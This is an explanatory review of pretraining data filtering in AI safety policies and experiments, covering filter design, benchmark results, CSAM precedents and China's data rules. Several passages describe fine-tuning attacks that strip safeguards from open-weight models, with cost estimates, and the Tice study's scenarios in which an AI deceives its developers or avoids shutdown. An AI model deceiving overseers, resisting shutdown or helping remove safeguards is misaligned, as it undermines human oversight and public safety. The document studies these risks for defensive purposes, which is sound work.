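# Pretraining data filtering in AI safety frameworks, codes of practice and model cards

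## What pretraining data filtering is, and which documents might count it

Pretraining data filtering is the removal or redaction of chosen material from the text a language model first learns from, so that the model does not learn it. For instance, a developer might remove documents that would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have shown in experiments that this can work, and some developers say they do it. It is less clear how much the practice counts in the documents companies and regulators use to manage AI risks: the safety policies developers publish, the codes and pledges they sign, and the reports they release with each model.

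The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that draws on more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building a language model. Developers first collect and clean the raw data. Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns a broad range of information from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves. They include fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

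Much safety work, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, happens in post-training. Filtering has to happen earlier, and a developer cannot easily do it later. The alternative is "unlearning", which means training a finished model to suppress something it already knows. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a post on Anthropic's research blog, notes that existing unlearning methods can have difficulty fully removing harmful content without damaging other abilities.

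The boundary between the stages is slightly unclear. Many developers finish the base model with a "midtraining" phase, adding higher-quality and more specialised text. In the experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), this phase made up the last tenth of base-model training. They note that "pretraining data" generally refers to all the unstructured data a model sees before post-training, including midtraining data. By that definition, a developer who filters the web text but not the midtraining data has filtered only part of the pretraining data, and may have missed the part with the most technical material.

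### How a filter works

A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers filter them with software. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a two-step filter. The first step searches the whole corpus for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, stayed in without further checks.

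A keyword list takes little computation but is imprecise, since a word like "pathogen" appears in hospital leaflets as well as in weapons research. The documents it flags can therefore go to a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that each one is unsafe. The developer removes documents that score above a preset threshold and trains the language model from scratch on the rest of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 labelled examples. It used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the language model, because the keyword list had already cleared most of the text.

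Chen and colleagues skipped the keyword step and used a classifier to score every document. Cost also limited their choice of classifier. The one that did best on their test documents used one of Anthropic's larger models, which was too expensive to run on the full corpus, so they used a much smaller model.

The threshold matters as much as the classifier. If a developer sets it low, the filter catches more of the harmful text (high recall) but also discards more harmless text (low precision). Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively for weapons material mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. Some of this trade-off arises because the filter keeps or drops whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tries to remove medical text, finds that only around 23% of documents contain no medical tokens (a token is a word or a fragment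 of one), while 37% are more than one-tenth medical. A document-level filter must therefore discard a lot of non-medical text or let a lot of medical text through. The paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

Two developers could both truthfully say they had filtered their data after doing quite different things. O'Brien and colleagues tried a strong and a weak filter on the same midtraining data. The strong filter removed 9.36% of the documents and the weak one removed 4.96%.

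### Three aims that share a name

The phrase "harmful content" can cover at least three aims, which call for different filters and rest on different evidence.

One purpose of filtering is to keep out illegal or sexual material. Developers commonly do this with lists of web addresses. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes one list of 13 million unsafe domains and another of 4.6 million addresses that targets spam and adult content. It also warns that blocklists and keyword matching can exclude a large amount of data by accident. There are good legal and ethical reasons for this filtering, but it has little bearing on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

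Another aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, chiefly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. The hope is that a model that never learned the relevant facts cannot supply them, however a user phrases the request. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can strip out such a model's safeguards by training it further (a fine-tuning attack). *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) starts from the premise that these attacks can rapidly undo unlearning, whereas filtering resists them better. The main difficulty is that much of the knowledge also has peaceful uses. In a post on GRAM, a related technique for controlling access to dangerous capabilities, Anthropic concedes that some of them might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two cleanly.

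Developers can also try to change what a model tends to do, rather than what it knows. Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to technical papers on systems that deceive their makers. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems behaving badly will learn to predict that AI assistants, including itself, behave that way. They tested this by removing text about AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, together about 9% of the pretraining data. For a separate model, they left everything in and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well. Both changes helped on their tests, and the addition helped more. Adding documents may therefore be more promising than filtering for this purpose. "Training-data intervention" is a better term for the wider family, which covers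 any deliberate change to training data for safety, whether filtering, redacting, down-weighting or adding material.

Evidence that filtering achieves one of these aims does not automatically apply to another. If a developer removes pornography, for example, that gives no reason to think its model knows less about nerve agents. O'Brien and colleagues had success removing biological knowledge, but two other groups had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a filter can cut off scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while toxicity, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge and can emerge anyway. Tice and colleagues' results complicate this account somewhat, since removing text about AI did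 shift a tendency in their models.

### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when they appear. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these policies concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously. They typically make "if-then" commitments, such as adding specified protections if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. The company applies the framework to its own release decisions, and governments, researchers and the public read it. These policies began as voluntary documents. California's Senate Bill 53 now sets transparency requirements for them, but each company still writes its own.

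A code of practice is a single text shared by many companies. The main example is the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which 13 independent experts wrote with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the EU AI Act is binding law, and the Commission regards the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Code's objectives, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces them, include the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

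The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs say they assumed while drafting the chapter that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. These companies commit to adopting a safety framework and to sending a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models, before they place a model on the market. They publish only summaries of the two documents, "as necessary", so the AI Office may learn things about a company's filtering that the public does not. The law firm BCLP notes that the Code's examples of safety mitigations include filtering and cleaning training data.

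Voluntary commitments are shorter pledges that companies sign, usually coordinated by governments or industry bodies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. The audience is mostly other governments and the public, and the pledges are not legally binding. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier commitments that found companies had kept them unevenly.

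The last type of document is the model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, tests, limits and safeguards. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They envisaged a record of one or two pages, and their worked examples covered a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. They intended the card for engineers, prospective buyers, policymakers and people affected by the model. Some developers now issue a "system card", which also covers the product around the model.

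In the original template, Mitchell and colleagues ask for full details of the data used to test a model, but accept that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", for example because the data is proprietary. A developer could also mention filtering under ethical considerations, where the card should list the strategies used to reduce risk. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and they recommend other checks as well, such as third-party audits. Their proposal was voluntary, whereas the EU AI Act and Senate Bill 53 now require some information about risks to be shared. Even so, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still describe the adoption of model and system cards as uneven.

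### Five points of comparison

Five terms help to distinguish a document that relies on filtering from one that only mentions it, and a developer that is obliged to filter from one that does so voluntarily.

| Point | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Named | A document lists filtering as a possible mitigation. | Filtering appears in a list of safeguards, with no claim about any particular model. |
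| Reported | A developer says that it filtered a particular model's data. | A statement in a model card or similar document. |
| Credited | A decision that a model is safe enough relies in part on the filtering. | A risk assessment that gives the filtering as one of its reasons. |
| Required | A rule or commitment obliges the developer to filter. | Wording such as "must" or "commits to", as opposed to "may" or "for example". |
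| Verified | Someone outside the developer has checked that it did the filtering and that the filtering worked. | Published findings from an outsider with access to the data, the filter or suitable comparison models. |

The points are not cumulative. A government could require filtering that nobody verifies, and a developer could report filtering that its own safety framework never names. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) only names it, listing data curation in a table of technical safeguards, with a note on its limits, but obliging nobody to use it.

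Suppose a hypothetical model card contains the sentence "We filtered the training data for safety." This sentence reports filtering, because it is a claim about a particular model, but it omits which of the three aims the developer had, whether the filter covered midtraining, and how much text was removed. It does not credit the filtering, because nothing links the filtering to the decision to release the model. It also does not verify the filtering, because the only evidence is the developer's word.

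To credit the filtering, the developer would have to write something like "the model did poorly on our weapons tests, we attribute that partly to the filter, and we judged the remaining risk acceptable for that reason." A practical obstacle is that safety frameworks commonly call for one test of a model's capabilities before the company applies its safeguards and a second assessment afterwards, while filtering comes before both. If the filter works, the model may score below the danger threshold on the first test, and the company may then record that there was no dangerous capability to guard against, without crediting the filter for the low score. The developer could train a second model on unfiltered data and compare the two, as both O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did, but that would be very expensive at the scale of a leading commercial model.

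Verification is also hard because a classifier can score well on sample documents and still make a poor filter. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the classifier that scored best on sample documents did not help when they added it to their filter as a second step. The resulting model did slightly better on questions about CBRN weapons than a model trained without filtering. An outside checker would therefore need to test the trained model as well as inspect the filter.

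Developers have so far published little that would allow this. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several companies' public mentions of filtering, and none gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". The same article quotes OpenAI's model card for an open-weight model, in which OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". This is more informative than the invented sentence because it identifies the stage and the main aim, but on its own it is still a report.

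## What the filtering experiments measured

Most of the public evidence on whether filtering works comes from a handful of experiments published since August 2025, which share a basic design. Researchers train one model on ordinary text and another on filtered text, keep the rest of the training as similar as they can, and compare the two. They want the filtered model to do worse on the unwanted subject and about as well on everything else.

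These experiments tested models on stand-ins for weapons-building ability, such as questions on virology or ordinary medicine. None measured whether a model could help someone build a weapon, partly because small models do too badly on harder tests for the results to be informative. A developer who cites these experiments is therefore assuming that results on the stand-ins carry over to weapons-building.

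### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They first released the study in August 2025, and ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published a peer-reviewed version in 2026.

The simplest filter removed the most data. This "strong" filter discarded every document flagged by the keyword list alone, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and a slightly larger share of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way and added the classifier only for midtraining. A more selective version, with the classifier at both stages and a higher threshold for removal, discarded just 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The 8–9% figure therefore applies to a crude and deliberately cautious filter, and other filters might remove much less.

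O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers used two stricter versions. The first leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second, a cloze test, presents each answer separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability, so that the model cannot compare the options.

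The table below shows these results and those of the Anthropic experiment discussed later in this section. Random guessing scores 25% on every test. The last column shows the drop in score divided by the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing.

| Experiment | Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | Multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 42% |
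| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | Multiple choice | 42.97% | 33.99% | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | Cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | All |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | Cloze | 36.34% | 26.77% | 84% |
| Chen and colleagues | Multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

Only the cloze scores fell to around chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models kept half or more of their lead over chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering such questions. The results therefore do not show that the filter removed all relevant knowledge. Filtering had little effect on other abilities. The average score on four general benchmarks was 56.05% without filtering, 55.53% with the strong filter and 57.88% with the weak one.

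O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Neither method was clearly better under ordinary questioning, as circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice and filtering did slightly better on the cloze test.

Filtering held up better than post-training safeguards when the researchers trained the models further. Earlier work had found that existing safeguards consistently fail within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one update to the model's parameters). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models'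 scores unchanged. This matters because many organisations fine-tune open models for their own purposes and could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think an attacker would find it harder to obtain good data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50 and write that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

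That claim goes somewhat further than the original result. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their models resisted for 10,000 steps, and did not report a full recovery by the end. The estimate also applies only if the attacker already has suitable data. Even so, it seems clear that the price of computing would not stop many people. For a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, the protection therefore depends largely on how scarce the data is.

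### What filtering costs

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most computation-heavy set-up, which used the classifier at both stages, added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. The weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% was used to generate example documents for training the classifier, which a developer would not need to repeat for every model. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering may add a smaller percentage as models grow.

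These percentages count arithmetic operations and leave out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors. Filtering looks more demanding when measured in chip time. The full filtering run occupied 80 high-end chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 chip-hours to train each of their models, which were the same size and used a similar amount of text. By that comparison, filtering took about a seventh as much chip time as training, presumably because the chips were idle for much of the filtering run. A large developer could still afford this. Neither figure includes training a comparison model on unfiltered data, which would take as much compute as training the filtered one.

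### Anthropic's 33%

Chen and colleagues ran their experiment at a company that sells leading models. Their filter covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. They tried six ways of detecting harmful documents, ranging from a list of names to a large model with written instructions. They then trained each pair of models from scratch on the same number of examples. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

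The headline result is that filtering reduced above-chance performance on WMDP, a test of harmful capabilities, by 33%. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and the filtered model answered 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so filtering cut the margin above chance from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8, a reduction of one-third.

Subtracting the 25% expected by chance is reasonable, because no filter can stop a model from guessing. But even after this subtraction, the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, answering about 31% of questions correctly compared with about 34%.

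The percentage is sensitive to error because the starting lead is small. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 41% if both scores were at the edges of their margins.

At the threshold that gave this result, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, general knowledge or natural science. The results for mathematics were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. They left for future work whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt would restore the lost performance. The experiment therefore supports a claim that filtering modestly reduces a model's knowledge, but it offers no evidence on how well the reduction would withstand an attack.

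### Removing tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, released in early 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced each medical token.

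Token filtering gave a better trade-off than document filtering because the models kept more of their ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

For the largest model, Rathi and Radford reported a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" from token filtering, meaning that a model trained on unfiltered data could learn to predict medical text equally well with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30-fold, and both slowdowns grew with model size. The 7,000-fold estimate deserves some caution because the training runs spanned only about a hundredfold range of computation, so it presumably extrapolates beyond the models they trained. It is also based on how well a model predicts medical text,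 which is only loosely related to how much the model could help someone.

Document filtering held up less well in their fine-tuning tests than in those of O'Brien and colleagues. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing an unlearning method. Replacing individual tokens raised the ratio to 13. The two studies used different subjects, models and post-training methods, so they do not contradict each other, but together they do not show that document filtering is always ten times as durable as the alternatives. Combining filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge may work better than any filter alone. Glarou and Jaggi did this for medical knowledge during pretraining. At one billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model's performance on medical text then took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering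 alone.

Rathi and Radford also checked whether filtering would interfere with later safety training. They taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model that had medical tokens replaced in its training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse ordinary ones notably more often.

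### Text about how AI behaves

Tice and colleagues wanted to change a model's tendencies, so they tested which actions it chose in 4,174 short scenarios, written with the help of a language model. Each scenario offers an AI assistant two actions, one acceptable and one "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For the models that received added text, the training data included synthetic documents matching some of the scenarios but not others, so the researchers could check whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

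| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |

Combining filtering with the added good examples did about as well as adding the examples alone. The additions worked better than filtering, and Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, while the added documents often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

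The advantage of the added documents persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven general benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour also behaved better than the unfiltered model after post-training.

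A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence of any strong tendency. The scenarios are also far simpler than real use, and the budget did not allow repeated training runs. The smaller effect of filtering fits the view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Tice and colleagues still think filtering could be useful for some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

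### Information supplied at the time of use

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage, so a model can still use a fact it never learned in training. This is a serious limitation of filtering now that many models can search the web, since a search tool could supply what the filter removed.

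O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model, so the model may add little. This seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task where the difficulty lies in collecting and interpreting many sources. They also suggest combining safeguards. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passage, and filtering and circuit breaking together resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone. However, no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

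When a model runs on a developer's own servers, the developer can also monitor what users ask and what the model retrieves. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering is still useful alongside monitoring, because a model without the background knowledge has to reason at length about the subject, which gives a monitor more chances to detect a dangerous request. Users can run open-weight models without any monitor, so developers of those models can't rely on monitoring in place of filtering.

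### Noisy labels and lost science

Filters also make mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they added further errors at random, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, especially with larger models, but this reduced performance generally.

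The loss of useful science is harder to judge from the published scores. O'Brien and colleagues checked for damage to benign biology with high-school and college-level questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because those topics overlap too much with WMDP. This is a sensible way to separate harmless knowledge from the target, but the result is little evidence of whether a virologist would find the filtered model useful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a similar open question for cybersecurity, where attack and defence draw on closely related skills.

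Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a full one. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could teach the model the missing material later without retraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping the sensitive information in a database that only trusted users' models can consult. Both arrangements depend on controlling access, so they suit hosted models much better than open-weight ones.

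### Whether filtering helps more capable models

Researchers disagree about whether filtering will remain effective as models improve. The optimistic case rests on experiments in which filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this trend, as did Maiwald and colleagues, who removed viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss in performance was on a single family of viruses, though, and fine-tuning reversed the loss for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

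The pessimistic case is that more capable models are better at filling gaps in their knowledge. They might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology, learn from the few documents that slip through, or look things up with tools. A narrow filter would then achieve little, and a broad one would remove much useful science. Rathi and Radford take this possibility seriously and suggest that the benefit of filtering could grow with model size up to a point and then shrink. However, the pessimistic case is mostly prediction, with little published data behind it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats the matter as unsettled, including whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

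Part of the disagreement may arise because the experiments measure the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size, while developers applying a safety framework usually assess whether a model's capability exceeds a fixed danger threshold. As Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models grew, they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size but still improved at predicting viral mutations. A developer could therefore show that its filter had a large effect and still have a model that crosses the threshold.

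No public test appears to match the scale of the leading commercial models. The largest language models of disclosed size in these comparisons have 6.9 billion parameters, which Tice and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in production. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues could cite only two series of language models as evidence of how the effect of filtering changes with model size. The largest models in those series had 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters.

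## Two precedents: sexual abuse imagery and China's rules on training data

Some companies have already promised to remove sexual abuse imagery from their training data, and China's rules direct companies to remove a much wider range of content. Although neither precedent is mainly about weapons knowledge, both are useful because their obligations are explicit, so readers can see what companies agreed to do and how anyone could check.

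### How OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and OpenAI wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content before training.

Staff wrote a description of each category, collected a few hundred examples of what did and did not belong in it, and trained classifiers on them. They then improved the classifiers in two ways. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that a classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless. To find harmful images it had missed, they searched the dataset for pictures similar to known examples it tended to get wrong.

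OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch nearly all the harmful images, accepting many false alarms. It reasoned that it could teach the model more later, but that making it forget something would be much harder. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent content when asked for it, although OpenAI gave no figure for the reduction. Filtering also worsened a gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost exclusively men.

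OpenAI suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Either would lead the filter to remove more images of women. Word counts from the captions supported this, since filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half dogs and half cats, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs but 50% of the cats. Cats now make up two-thirds of what is left, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI set the weights by training another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, so it didn't have to choose categories by hand. If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image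 got a weight of four, because images like it were four times as common there as in the filtered one.

With the new weights, the changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% in either direction. Reweighting can't bring back a subject that a filter has removed entirely. Checking word counts took OpenAI only a few minutes, and a developer filtering text for weapons knowledge could do something similar, for example to see whether the filter had removed a disproportionate amount of writing about vaccines.

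### Abuse material in LAION-5B

OpenAI decided for itself what to remove and whether to tell anyone. Outsiders could see more of LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion pairs of images and text (Fortune, 2023). In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included child sexual abuse material, or CSAM (Thiel, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). Developers had used the dataset to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

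The researchers used hashing, which converts each image into a short digital fingerprint that software can compare with the fingerprints of known abuse images. They identified more than 1,000 exploitative images after checking only part of the dataset, so it probably contained many more, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then validated the findings with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that LAION took its datasets offline while it investigated, and that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April.

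This is a rare case of outsiders checking training data and publishing what they found. They could do it because the dataset was public and child-protection organisations already kept lists of known illegal images. An outsider looking for weapons knowledge in a commercial model's training data would usually have neither access to the data nor a comparable list.

Fortune reports that the Stanford group urged anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them, because the data is hard to clean up afterward.

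### The pledges of 2024

Four months later, ten companies adopted the Safety by Design principles in an initiative led by two non-profits, the child-safety group Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Thorn, 2024). Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July.

The principle on training data is to "responsibly source your training datasets, and safeguard them from CSAM and CSEM". CSEM, or child sexual exploitation material, is a wider category than CSAM and can include sexualised images of children without nudity. Companies agree to avoid data with a known risk of containing such material or to mitigate that risk, to detect and remove any such material, and to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities.

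They also agree to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content. Both kinds of material may be lawful, but a model trained on both might combine them to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none.

There is some room for discretion. Meta (2024) announced that it would follow the principles "as appropriate".

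In September 2024, the White House announced further pledges on "image-based sexual abuse", which covers CSAM and intimate images of adults shared without their consent. These built on broader commitments on AI risks that companies had made in 2023. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to "responsibly sourcing their datasets and safeguarding them from image-based sexual abuse" (White House, 2024). Common Crawl is a non-profit whose archive of web pages is widely used as pretraining data, so the pledge covered a data supplier as well as companies that train models.

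All the signatories except Common Crawl also committed to removing nude images from training datasets, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". This covers more than abusive images, presumably because a filter cannot detect from a picture whether the person in it consented. However, the condition lets each company decide when the promise applies. The announcement contains no reporting schedule for these pledges. Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn* notes that there are no consequences for breaking them and that Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta did not take part.

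### What the companies reported

Safety by Design includes a promise to publish progress. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic initially reported every quarter, but Thorn has since moved all participating companies to annual reports (Thorn, 2025). The first annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), covers April 2024 to April 2025.

In one of the more informative accounts, Google said it filters at several stages, using both hashing and classifiers, and that in 2025 it found "a number of instances" of CSAM in datasets it was preparing for training. It reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the US. Anthropic said it was "in the process of adopting" measures to keep abuse material out of its training data. It was setting up hashing and had begun using a general filter for sexual content on images collected from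 the web. Anthropic did not release any image-generating models during the period, which may explain why this work was less advanced.

Meta said its filtering covered the data for its Llama language models, except datasets that people had fully reviewed and data from platforms that appeared to screen out CSAM themselves. One of its criteria was whether a platform publicly claimed to do so, which means Meta's assurance depends partly on what other companies say about their own moderation.

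Figures in these reports can be less reassuring than they look. Mistral AI said it had checked 100% of its datasets for CSAM and CSEM, but Portnoff and Simpson explain that the number refers to its general filter for sexual content. Stability AI detected no CSAM, but it had compared only a subset of its current training data with the lists of known images. OpenAI had published far more about DALL·E 2, but it told Thorn only that it "takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content from training data".

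Thorn did not audit any of these claims. *Safety by Design* (2025), its summary of the first year, warns that general adult-content filters can miss signs specific to CSAM, and that removing CSAM is not enough if a model can still combine children with adult sexual content. It also recommends independent evaluation but acknowledges that the law restricts who may handle the material. Companies have a strong reason to filter CSAM because it is illegal, but its illegality also makes their filtering harder to check.

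### China's sampling tests

China's rules are much more specific about how clean the data must be. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, released a technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, known as TC260-003. It applies to companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the document supports the security assessment in Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI.

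A national standard followed, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents define training data to include pretraining data, so a company cannot comply by cleaning only its fine-tuning examples.

The main steps are the same in both:

1. Before collecting data from a source, the company assesses it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful ("illegal and unhealthy" in the English translation), the company may not collect from that source. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset.
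2. After collecting the data, the company checks each source again. The same 5% limit applies to using the data for training.
3. The company filters the data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
4. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items. At least 96% must be acceptable.
5. Software checks a random sample of at least 10% of the data. At least 98% must be acceptable.

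Suppose a company is considering a discussion forum and a news site. It samples 1,000 pages from each and finds prohibited content on 70 forum pages and 30 news pages. The forum's 7% is over the limit, so the company must leave it out. The news site is at 3%, and a second check after collection gives 4%, so the company may use it.

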